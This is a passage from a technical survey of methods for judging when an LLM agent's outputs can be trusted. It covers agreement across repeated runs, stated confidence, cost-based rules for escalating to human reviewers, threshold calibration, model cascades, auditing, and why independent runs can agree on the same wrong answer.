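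Longer tasks show the same weakness. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of difficult research questions. They tracked the agent's stated confidence at each step and several measures based on token probabilities. Halfway through a run, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. One reason is that agents often abandon a line of search, so low confidence during that search has little bearing on the final answer. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run.

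### How far Mehta's conclusions reach

Mehta gives a bound on how far the agreement score can be from the true probability of the model's favourite answer. For ten runs, the bound is 0.43 with 95% confidence. His proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, to the votes for one fixed answer. But the score is the share of whichever answer wins, which is a different quantity. In the example with two equally likely answers and three runs, a fixed answer's share averages 0.5, while the score averages 0.75. Choosing the answer from some of the runs and measuring its share in the others would fix the proof.

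The bound also gives little information about the tasks that pass a threshold. Suppose that every task has two equally likely answers and the operator requires ten matching runs. About one task in 512 will pass. For those tasks, Mehta's bound implies that the favourite answer has a true probability of at least 0.57, but the true probability is 0.5. The bound holds for 95% of tasks before selection, but in this example the operator selects the tasks for which it fails.

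Mehta also compared the agreement rule with a conformal method, which uses tasks with known answers to choose a threshold. He set the threshold on 70% of the questions and tested it on the rest, over 500 random splits. Both methods gave similar accuracy at the same coverage, because both rank the questions by agreement and so accept mostly the same ones. Mehta concluded that agreement achieves this accuracy without labelled data, but an operator still needs labelled questions to estimate the error rate. Without them, an operator who accepted three matching answers could not have known that 12% of those accepted would be wrong with Claude and 27% with Gemini.

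Another experiment used 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five runs per model. The number of steps varied least for Claude and most for Llama, with GPT-5 and Gemini in between. The order was the same on HotpotQA, which suggests that some models are generally more consistent than others. The results do not show that consistency predicts correct patches, because Mehta had the share of solved issues for only three of the models and only ten tasks, all from one project.

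### Asking the agent how confident it is

Mehta asked Claude, GPT-5 and Llama to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate call after each run. On 100 questions with five runs each, the ratings had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48, compared with 0.65, 0.73 and 0.74 for agreement. Combining the two did not improve on agreement alone.

Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The confidence the agent stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. For two of the models, they compared it with ten scores computed from eight runs. Stated confidence beat all ten on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, discrete semantic entropy did better than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.783 versus 0.763 for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.822 versus 0.744 for GLM-4.7.

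The models, questions and prompts all differed, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. Timing is one candidate, since Li and colleagues' agents stated their confidence throughout the run and only the last value was reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence at several points in runs by four models and found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An operator should record the agent's final confidence in a pilot, since it costs almost nothing and may predict errors better than four extra runs.

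### Tests on newer models

In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Mehta's sequence count on GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They ran each model ten times per task in ALFWorld, in WebShop and in AppWorld, where agents write code that calls simulated apps. A task counted as successful if at least half of its runs succeeded. The table averages AUROC over the three models.

| Score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | Average |
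|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct action sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.632 |
| Agreement on tool arguments | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence | 0.857 | 0.797 | 0.653 | 0.769 |
| GraphACM | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 | 0.811 |

The sequence count was no better than chance on AppWorld, probably because almost every run there takes a slightly different route. GraphACM avoids this by comparing what runs do when they reach the same state. For each state $v$, it calculates $S_v$, the share of pairs of visiting runs that took the same action there, or zero if only one run reached the state. It then combines the states:

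$$S_G = \frac{\sum_v n_v S_v}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $n_v$ is the number of runs that visited the state and $T_i$ is the number of actions in run $i$. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs, 20 matched, so the first state scored 0.44. All ten runs later reached the same second countertop, acted identically from there and succeeded. The detour lowered the score only for the states where it happened.

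GraphACM did better than stated confidence on average, but it needs ten runs and a definition of "the same state" for each environment. Its low AUROC on WebShop shows a weakness of comparing actions, because nearly every run there searches, clicks on a product and buys it, whether or not it is the right product. The three models tested are small or mid-sized, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

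With weak models, higher agreement can predict failure. In a test on airline customer-service tasks, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The model never solved 31 of the 50 tasks and solved only one in every run, so its runs often agreed because they failed in similar ways.

### Scoring a single run

Rerunning a long task is expensive, and some tasks allow only one attempt. *GRUET* (Liang, Hu and Zhang, 2026) scores a single run by resampling the model's reasoning and proposed action from the same state at each turn, without executing the extra proposals. It merges steps that mean the same thing and links the resulting steps in a graph. A turn's score rises with the number of branches and with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. Each link multiplies a step's contribution by 0.1, so a difference in the proposed action counts more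 than one in the reasoning before it. The run's score is the average of its turn scores.

Liang and colleagues tested GRUET on five coding benchmarks with nine open-weight models, leaving out model-benchmark pairs where the model solved almost everything or nothing. GRUET's average AUROC was 0.755. Semantic entropy, also computed at each turn and averaged, scored 0.584, and stated confidence, averaged the same way, scored 0.557. This is further evidence against averaging confidence over a run, though the comparison did not include the final-step confidence that worked for Li and colleagues.

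GRUET scores a single run, but it requires many extra model calls. It used 14 extra samples per turn by default, so a SWE-bench run of about 40 turns needed about 560 extra calls. Five complete runs would take about 200 calls in total, plus tool use. A version that resamples only the first turn scored 0.661 on average. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues, it performed at chance for the Qwen models, with an AUROC of 0.50 compared with 0.68 for the full method. Both versions also need token probabilities.

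The study does not compare GRUET with agreement across complete runs, so it gives no reason to replace five runs with one when an operator can do all five. GRUET makes more sense when the agent cannot repeat a task, for example because its tools change something that the operator can't copy or restore. In that case, the operator should first compare GRUET with the agent's final stated confidence, which takes at most one extra call to obtain.

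## Setting the rule for accepting or escalating an output

Knowing how often the agent is wrong at each agreement score does not yet settle which outputs to accept. That also depends on what a mistake costs and what a review costs. Let $e(s)$ be the share of outputs with score $s$ that are wrong, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong output, and $R$ the cost of a review. Accepting an output costs $e(s)L$ on average, and sending it to a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs $R$. The operator should therefore escalate when

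$$e(s) > \frac{R}{L}$$

If a review costs €5 and a wrong refund costs €50, the operator should review outputs at every score where more than 10% are wrong.

### The rule on 1,000 tasks

In Mehta's results for GPT-5, the vote over three runs was right 80.1% of the time, and 88.1% of the time on the 55.2% of questions where all three agreed. At these rates, an operator who requires unanimity on 1,000 such tasks accepts 552 outputs, of which about 66 are wrong. The other 448 go to a reviewer, and about 133 of them (30%) are wrong.

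With a perfect reviewer, this rule is the cheapest policy when a review costs between about 12% and 30% as much as an error. If reviews cost less than that, it is cheaper to check the unanimous answers too, and if they cost more, it is cheaper to accept every answer without review. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 tasks when an error costs €100.

| Cost of one review | Accept everything | Review everything | Review only when the runs disagree |
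|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | €19,900 | €5,000 | €8,840 |
| €20 | €19,900 | €20,000 | €15,560 |
| €40 | €19,900 | €40,000 | €24,520 |

A random selection of 448 tasks would contain about 89 errors, 44 fewer than a selection of the same size based on the agreement score. Even at the most favourable review cost, the extra runs therefore save at most the cost of 44 errors per 1,000 tasks. Mehta estimates that two extra runs cost 2 to 10 cents per question, so they can pay for themselves only if an error costs at least \$0.45 to \$2.30.

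The threshold should depend on the cost of an error, which often differs from task to task. In the earlier test on 100 disputes, the vote was wrong 10% of the time at a score of 1, 20% at 0.8, 40% at 0.6 and 70% at 0.4. Suppose a review costs €5 and a wrong decision costs roughly the amount in dispute. For a €20 dispute, the ratio $R/L$ is 25%, so the operator can accept scores of 0.8 and above. For €40 it is 12.5%, so the operator can accept only unanimous answers. For €120 it is about 4%, below the error rate of even unanimous answers, so a person should review every dispute of that size.

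The rule applies to the error rate at each score, but it is easy to use the average across several scores by mistake. If $R/L$ is 15%, reviewing disputes that score exactly 0.8 saves money, because 20% of them are wrong. The average error rate for all disputes scoring at least 0.8 is only 13.3%, because unanimous disputes are wrong less often, so applying the rule to that average would mean accepting the 0.8 disputes without review.

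### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose that the reviewer leaves a share $m$ of the wrong outputs wrong and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. Review then reduces the error rate by $e(1-m) - (1-e)h$, and the operator should escalate when

$$e(s)\,(1-m) - \big(1-e(s)\big)\,h > \frac{R}{L}$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $h = 0.05$, the reviewer corrects about 107 of the 133 errors in the escalated GPT-5 tasks and introduces about 16 new ones. About 108 of the 1,000 final answers are then wrong, compared with 66 with a perfect reviewer. Requiring unanimity is now worthwhile only if a review costs between 5% and 20% as much as an error.

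A fallible reviewer can also make good outputs worse. At these rates, reviewing any group of outputs with an error rate below 5.9% adds more mistakes than it removes, even if the review is free. An operator can estimate $m$ and $h$ by mixing tasks with known answers into the review queue.

### Calibrating the threshold on labelled tasks

Some operators would rather set a limit on errors than put a price on them, for example that at most 5% of accepted outputs may be wrong. An operator who checks 59 accepted outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because at a true rate of 5% the chance of 59 correct outputs in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. If the check finds one error, the same confidence requires 93 outputs, and if it finds two, it requires 124. A limit of 1% requires 299 outputs without an error. Only accepted outputs count, so at GPT-5's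 coverage of 55.2% the operator needs to label about 107 tasks to get 59 accepted outputs.

The same reasoning works for any number of errors. If $w$ of $n$ accepted outputs are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is

$$U = \sup\{\,r : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, r) \leq w) \geq \delta\,\}$$

This is the largest error rate at which $w$ or fewer errors would occur with probability at least $\delta$, where $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In the test on 100 disputes, 4 of the 40 unanimous answers were wrong, which gives an observed error rate of 10% and an upper bound of 21%.

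Suppose that the company labels 500 disputes, gets the same proportions, and wants at most 15% of accepted outputs to be wrong.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 40 | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 23.6% |

Going by the observed rates, the operator would choose 0.8. The upper bounds support only 1.0.

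Trying several thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes raises the chance of keeping a bad one that passed by luck. With five thresholds, each tested at 95% confidence, that chance can be as high as 25%. The simplest correction is to test each at 99%, which raises the number of error-free outputs needed for a 5% error limit from 59 to 90.

In a less conservative method, the operator tests the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails. This needs no further correction because the operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$. In the table, 1.0 passes and 0.8 fails, so the operator stops testing and keeps 1.0.

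### The guarantee in "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) builds a system around this ordered test. It applies the test to language models that judge which of two texts is better, and a choice is correct if most human annotators would make it. The user sets a tolerated disagreement rate $\alpha$ and an error level $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure returns a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. The printed proof treats the chosen threshold as if it were fixed in advance, but the argument about the first bad threshold closes this gap.

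The confidence score measures agreement across prompts. The program prompts the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4 on one benchmark, this score had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the probability from a single prompt. The score still reached 0.705 when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular annotators.

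If the score is too low, the program sends the comparison to a stronger judge. If the last judge's score is also too low, the program returns no verdict. The operator calibrates each judge only on the comparisons that earlier judges sent onward. With three judges, each test uses $\delta/3$, so that the chance of a bad threshold anywhere in the chain stays below $\delta$.

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a summarisation dataset, with 500 labelled examples for calibration, a target of 90% agreement and $\delta = 0.1$. It met the target in 90.8% of the splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the comparisons. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was low enough, it gave a verdict on slightly more comparisons, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. Taking the judge's stated probability at face value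 met the target in 42.0% of the splits.

Whether the system saves money depends on the number of prompts per judge. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, GPT-4 decided only 17.5% of the comparisons that received a verdict. But with five prompts per judge, the system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

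An operator who uses this method should check that the strictest threshold accepts enough tasks to pass its test. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, 21 accepted tasks are too few even if all of them are correct, and if the strictest threshold fails, the procedure stops and accepts nothing. With five runs per task, the strictest threshold is unanimity, which usually accepts plenty of tasks.

### When the tasks change

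The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that unanimous answers are wrong 4% of the time on ordinary disputes and 20% of the time on disputes under a new kind of contract. If disputes under the new contracts grow from 5% of accepted tasks during calibration to 40% later, the error rate among accepted tasks rises from 4.8% to 10.4%. The agreement scores might not change, since the runs agree on both kinds of dispute.

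Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, and the procedure still met the target in 91.0% of the splits. This is encouraging, but the users and their questions came from the same source in both sets. A new contract type could be a much larger change, and the theorem does not cover even this smaller one. A new model, prompt or tool also calls for recalibration.

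### More runs, a stronger model or a person

The cost rule also applies when there are several destinations to choose from. For each one, the operator adds its price to the expected cost of the errors it would leave uncorrected, then picks the destination with the lowest total. The table uses invented figures for a dispute whose current answer has a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Destination | Price | Chance of error afterwards | Total if an error costs €100 | Total if an error costs €500 |
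|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as it is | €0 | 30% | €30.00 | €150.00 |
| Ten more runs | €0.50 | 29% | €29.50 | €145.50 |
| Stronger model | €1 | 18% | €19.00 | €91.00 |
| Person | €20 | 6% | €26.00 | €50.00 |

The operator has to measure the error rates on tasks that they would escalate. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on tasks where a weaker model's runs disagree.

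More runs help only when two answers received similar vote counts by chance in a small sample. Bahuguna's rule, which added samples when agreement was low, was no more accurate than taking 64 samples every time.

### Cascades of models

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, arrange groups of existing models in a cascade of tiers, from cheap to expensive. If a large enough share of the models in a tier agree, the program returns their answer. Otherwise it moves up a tier. The method requires no training.

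Whether this saves money depends on the price gap between tiers. If each of $k$ small models costs a fraction $\gamma$ of the large one and a share $d$ of tasks moves up, the average cost relative to always using the large model is

$$k^{1-\rho}\,\gamma + d$$

Here $\rho$ runs from 0, when the small models run one after another, to 1, when running them together costs no more than running one. With three small models, each at a tenth of the large model's price, and 40% of tasks escalated, the total cost is 70% of that of using the large model alone. If each small model is half the large model's price, the total is 190%. Running the models in parallel shortens the wait, but commercial services charge for every call, so $\rho$ should be zero when calculating what they cost.

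Kolawole and colleagues report reductions of up to 14 times in communication between local devices and the cloud, 3 times in processor rental costs, and 2 to 25 times in the average price of calls to commercial models. The price reduction is relative to other cascades, not to sending everything to the large model.

That method suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) extends it to free text by measuring how similar the small models' outputs are. The program returns the output closest to the others if it is similar enough to them, and otherwise calls Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows quality when each cascade may use 40% of the large model's compute. The third column of results is for a cascade that relies on token probabilities from a single small model.

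| Task | Large model | Semantic cascade | Token-probability cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (SQuAD) | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.267 | 0.261 | 0.259 |
| French to English translation | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.744 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.807 | 0.750 | 0.776 |

The semantic cascade was also faster, taking 163 milliseconds instead of 410 to reach 98% of the large model's quality on SQuAD. The exception was TriviaQA, where it did worse than the cascade based on token probabilities. This is probably because the models had to answer from memory, and comparing outputs cannot supply a fact missing from all the small models. Soiffer and colleagues report results for the best combination of small models on each task, so an operator who has to choose one in advance will probably get somewhat worse results.

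In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested a cascade with newer models. Two open-weight models solve each problem once. If they agree, the program accepts their answer. If not, it adds answers from two more models and takes the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Two models | Four models | Cascade | Problems escalated | Calls per problem | Repeated runs of one model, same number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
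| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 3% | 2.07 | 96.1% |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 11% | 2.22 | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 31.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 70% | 3.40 | 28.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 60% | 3.20 | 36.7% |

The cascade matches the four-model vote on every benchmark, almost entirely because once two of the four models agree, another answer can at most tie with theirs. The cascade therefore stops a four-model vote early, and its match with the full vote is not evidence that the accepted answers are right. It saves many calls on easy problems but few on GPQA, where most problems need all four. The GPQA scores are strikingly low for models of this generation, so a limit on output length or an error in reading the answers may have affected them.

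The better evidence for accepting agreed answers comes from problems on which all four models agreed. On MATH-500, they agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, they agreed on only 13% and were right on 77% of those, so no agreement threshold for this panel would meet a 10% error limit. Liu also reports that all unanimous answers on AIME 2024 were right, but there were only ten, so the result is consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

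### Handing over before the run ends

Everything so far waits for the runs to finish. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let a small agent start each task and pass control to Claude Opus 5 as soon as it seems likely to fail. There is no vote. The program reads the small model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model as it writes an action, and compares it with states saved from earlier runs:

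$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h)$$

where the two terms are squared distances from state $h$ to the average successful and failed states, adjusted for how widely the states normally vary. A high value means that the current state looks more like past failures. The program checks once before the first action and again after every step.

The operator chooses the share of tasks to hand over, not an error rate. If the target is half of all tasks and 20% are handed over before the first action, the step checks must flag 37.5% of the rest. Wang and colleagues set the step threshold from the highest score in each saved run, because a single high score triggers a handover. Even a threshold that only 5% of steps exceed would trigger a handover in 64% of 20-step runs, if steps exceeded it independently of each other.

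The table gives results on OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents perform by operating a computer through its screen. "Random" means handing over the same share of tasks, chosen at random.

| Small agent | Alone | Random | LEASH | Tasks handed over | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 45% | \$0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 64% | \$0.41 |
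| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 43% | \$0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 51% | \$0.36 |

Opus 5 working alone completed 72.9% of the tasks at \$0.51 each. LEASH with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched that rate for 19% less by combining handovers with continued monitoring. After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring the run, and when its score is high, the program makes Opus reconsider its next action with more reasoning. Without this monitoring, LEASH completed 67.9% of tasks, six points more than random handover and five fewer than Opus alone.

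The step score only weakly predicted whether the agent would complete its current subgoal, with an AUROC of 0.61 for Nemotron-3 and 0.58 for Qwen3.8-27B. The timing of handovers still mattered, because on the tasks that LEASH handed over most often, it completed 64.6% at \$0.67 each, compared with 60.4% at \$0.79 when the handovers came at shuffled times. The method requires access to the small model's hidden states and about 100 earlier tasks with known outcomes. It also predicts only whether the small agent will fail, and handing over is a waste if the stronger agent will fail too.

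### Limiting what an escalation can do

When a step fails, an operator may want a model to try to repair it before involving a person. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for calculations of how crystals change structure. Fixed program code checks every step. If a check fails, the system applies a stored rule for that error if it has one. Otherwise, a language model picks from a list of permitted fixes. If that does not resolve the error, a person decides what to do, and the answer becomes a new rule. The same check then runs again, so the model never decides whether its own fix worked.

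Manna and colleagues tested the recovery step on 53 recorded failures. With every listed fix available, nine language models chose correctly in 72% to 91% of decisions, and most of their mistakes came on failures where the right response was to stop. When the program offered only the fixes that apply to the error, the models chose correctly in 85% to 97% of decisions, and 0.17% of their choices were harmful.

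Stored rules alone were correct on 96% of the failures, compared with 92% for rules backed by Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is probably because a system without a model passes every unfamiliar failure to a person, which is often correct. The rules also had an advantage because the researchers had written them from the same projects that supplied the failures. When the rules from each failure's own project were removed, the figure fell to 89%, and every case the system no longer got right went to a person. In a related test on 53 deliberately broken runs, adding the model reduced hand-offs to people from 34 to 27.

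The checks mattered more than the choice of model. When Manna and colleagues tried 124 alternative fixes with the checks switched off, the system accepted wrong results from 20 of them. With the checks on, it accepted no wrong results. These tests replayed stored calculations. In the four live runs, every check passed at the first attempt, so the recovery step has not been tested on a real failure there. An operator could also ask the model to choose a fix several times and apply one only if it is chosen in most of the repeats. This would filter out occasional mistakes, but not a wrong fix that the model chooses consistently.

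### When people would disagree too

Some tasks have no single right answer for a reviewer to find. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) studied decisions to keep or remove possibly hateful comments. They gave GPT-5.4 Nano five prompts, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then sorted 1,000 comments by whether at least four of the five decisions matched and whether the written justifications were similar. The last column shows the average disagreement among human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1.

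| Decisions | Justifications | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four match | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| At least four match | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |

Escalating every split decision would have sent 76% of the comments to people. Wawer and Chudziak argue for prioritizing comments where the agents cite similar considerations but reach different decisions. Their method had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five votes and 0.64 for agreement among ten samples from one prompt.

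The table supports only part of their account. They suggest automating decisions when the agents' votes and justifications agree, but annotators disagreed more on those comments than on comments where the agents voted the same way for different reasons. The group has only 41 comments, so the difference may be due to chance. The advantage also disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so an operator who repeats one agent should not expect it.

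More importantly, Wawer and Chudziak predict disagreement among people, not errors by the agents. Sending a contested comment to one reviewer adds only one more opinion, so the operator may need a clearer policy or several reviewers instead. They did not measure how reviewers would perform or how much time reviewers would need.

### Keeping the review queue manageable

In the GPT-5 example, reviewing the 448 escalated tasks at five minutes each takes about 37 hours. About 315 of them are already right, so the reviewer will approve seven out of ten. Someone who does this all day may start approving outputs without reading them closely, which raises $m$. Showing the reviewer the competing answers and the first step where the runs differed should save time. Hiding which answer won the vote may help prevent automatic approval.

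If there are more escalated tasks than reviewers can handle, the operator should rank them by expected loss, $e(s)L$, instead of by agreement alone. A €500 dispute with a 20% chance of error has an expected loss of €100, compared with €35 for a €50 dispute with a 70% chance. If some reviews take longer than others, it is better to rank tasks by expected loss per minute of review. The operator should also decide in advance what to do when the queue overflows, for example after a broken tool makes the runs disagree on everything. Holding tasks back is usually safer than lowering the threshold to clear the backlog.

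### Logging decisions and auditing accepted outputs

For each task, the log should record the output of every run, the groups that the matching rule formed, the score, the threshold, and the decision. It should also record the versions of the model, prompt and tools, because a score may mean something different under another version. For escalated tasks, it should add the reviewer's answer and the time taken. IRIS stores a hash with its records. The hash is a short code computed from their contents, so it no longer matches if someone alters them.

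Reviewed tasks provide new labels without extra work, but only for outputs below the threshold. Complaints are a poor substitute for labels on accepted outputs, because customers will probably report receiving too little but probably won't report receiving too much. The operator therefore needs to check a random sample of accepted outputs, ideally by having someone redo each task without seeing the agent's answer.

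The sample size depends on the purpose. Finding no errors in 59 randomly chosen outputs supports an upper limit of 5% on the error rate, as it did in calibration. Measuring an error rate of around 12% to within three percentage points takes about 450 checks. With 100 checks, the margin is about six points.

It often makes sense to check expensive tasks more often, but the estimate then has to correct for this. If the operator checks output $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 when that output is wrong, the estimated error rate among $N$ accepted outputs is

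$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{checked}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose that 500 of the 552 accepted disputes are small and 52 are large. The operator checks 50 of the small ones at random and finds five errors, then checks all the large ones and finds three. Each error found in a small dispute stands for ten, so the estimate is 53 errors in 552, or 9.6%. Dividing the eight errors found by the 102 checks would give 7.8%, which is too low because the sample overrepresents large disputes, and they had a lower error rate.

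If an audit finds more errors than the limit allows, the operator should raise the threshold or review everything until there are enough new labels to calibrate again. The operator can also sort the audited errors by task type, contract and software version to see whether the problem is general or comes from one group of tasks that can be escalated separately.

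## When the runs agree on a wrong answer

Suppose a company changed a customer's contract in March, but its database still holds the old version. The invoice agent runs five times on a dispute, and each run reads the old contract and returns 120 euros. The agreement score is 1, but the correct amount is 100 euros. Nothing in the five outputs distinguishes this dispute from one that all five runs got right.

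The agreement score estimates how concentrated the model's answers are, but the vote is right only if they are concentrated on the correct answer. In many of the tests so far, votes with higher agreement were also more likely to be correct, because wrong answers tend to vary more than correct ones. An operator can trust a high score only as far as that tendency holds.

### How widely the mistakes must scatter

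Khanbayov and Kurban turned this condition into a threshold. Let $p_y$ be the probability that a run gives the correct answer, $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong answer, and $\pi$ the larger of the two, which is what the agreement score estimates. Suppose that no wrong answer accounts for more than a share $1/L$ of the errors:

$$\beta \leq \frac{1-p_y}{L}$$

If a wrong answer leads, then $\pi = \beta$, so

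$$\pi \leq \frac{1-p_y}{L} \leq \frac{1}{L}$$

So if $\pi$ is above $1/L$, the leading answer must be correct. When the errors always split evenly between two answers, $L$ is 2 and any $\pi$ above one half is enough. When all the errors can fall on one answer, $L$ is 1 and the threshold is 1. No probability can exceed 1, so no amount of agreement guarantees that the answer is correct.

The threshold applies to an answer's true probability, but over a few runs, the answer's share of the votes can exceed the threshold even when its true probability does not. If two wrong answers each have probability 0.45 and the correct one has 0.1, $L$ is 2 and neither wrong answer has a probability above one half. Yet in five runs, one of the two wrong answers will get at least four votes 26% of the time. The value of $L$ also has to hold for every task where the operator relies on it, and computing it requires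 the correct answers.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured $L$ on three small models that answer questions about images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B). They did not test agents. A program drew each chart in eight styles from known data, so every question had an exact answer. Among questions where a wrong answer led, the median $L$ was 1.33 for the two Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2, which gives thresholds of 0.75 and 0.67.

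A median is a poor basis for a threshold, though, because about half of those questions have a smaller $L$. On 27% to 31% of those questions, $L$ was exactly 1. Sampling eight answers per chart probably underestimates $L$ somewhat, since a rare second mistake may not appear among them. Even so, when agreement was highest, the models were wrong on 8% to 14% of charts.

An operator can estimate $L$ from a pilot by taking each dispute where a wrong answer gets the most votes and dividing the number of wrong runs by the number that gave the most common wrong answer. Ten wrong runs split eight to two give 1.25. A single dispute on which all ten wrong runs return 95 lowers $L$ for the whole set to 1, so the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a way to certify outputs.

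### Training a model on its own consensus

Using saved runs with high agreement as training data can make the vote less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers over the eight drawings, without checking them. In all five repetitions, agreement rose on chart types left out of the training, while the vote's accuracy on them fell by 10 to 27 points. Accuracy on the chart types used for training fell by 4 to 21 points.

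They explain the result by arguing that such training strengthens the leading answer without changing which answer leads. This would explain the higher agreement but not all of the loss. If the same answers had stayed in the lead, the vote's accuracy would not have changed, so the training must also have put some wrong answers ahead of right ones.

The experiment covered one model and one training setup, and an earlier study by Kaya and colleagues reported gains from a related method on natural images. Still, an operator who wants to train an agent on accepted outputs should first have someone check a sample of them, and should recalibrate the threshold after training, because the new agent's runs may agree more often even if its accuracy hasn't improved.

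### What the outputs cannot reveal

A more sophisticated statistic than the agreement score would not solve the problem. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove this for agents that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a customer's claim is valid. Let $Y$ be the true answer and $A$ the decision that some rule makes from the agents' outputs. The proof assumes that the agents share a representation $Z$ of the case, and that their outputs depend on the truth only through $Z$. For the invoice agent, $Z$ could be the contract record that every run reads.

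For a given record $z$, let $\eta$ be the probability that the claim is valid and $g$ the probability that the rule accepts it. The decision is then right with probability

$$g\,\eta + (1-g)(1-\eta) \leq \max(\eta,\; 1-\eta)$$

because the left side is an average of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. The chance of an error is therefore at least the smaller of the two, and averaging over all records gives

$$P(A \neq Y) \geq \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(Z),\; 1-\eta(Z))\big]$$

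The number of runs does not appear in this formula. Suppose the record points to the right decision 98% of the time in four fifths of disputes, and 70% of the time in the rest, where the contract scan is poor. Then at least $0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 7.6\%$ of decisions will be wrong, whether the operator uses five runs or five hundred.

The second half of the theorem concerns detection. The outputs depend on the records and on how the agents respond to them, not on $\eta$, which describes how well the records match reality. A company with accurate records and a company with outdated ones could therefore see the same pattern of votes. If the records fully determine the decision, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100% without any change in the outputs. Some statistical methods, such as Dawid–Skene, estimate each rater's error rate from agreement alone, but Chang and Zhang point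 out that they have to assume the truth is what makes the raters agree.

How far this applies to repeated runs depends on what $Z$ includes. If $Z$ includes everything the runs read, their outputs can depend on the truth only through $Z$, so the main assumption holds almost automatically. The minimum error rate may then be zero, since a complete and accurate file can settle every dispute. But the runs may still all misread the file in the same way, and nobody could detect this from their outputs alone.

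The theorem is consistent with the earlier findings that agreement predicts errors. Those studies established the connection on tasks with known answers, while the theorem is about what an operator can learn without known answers. An operator can still get around this limit by using an agent that reads different evidence, such as the signed contract itself, because that changes $Z$.

### Why independent runs make the same mistake

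Wrong runs can agree simply because the model prefers one wrong answer to a question. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement this explains, using batches of repeated answers to the same question. For each batch in which a wrong answer won, they used the question's other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the agreement in simulated batches that a wrong answer won with the agreement in the real ones.

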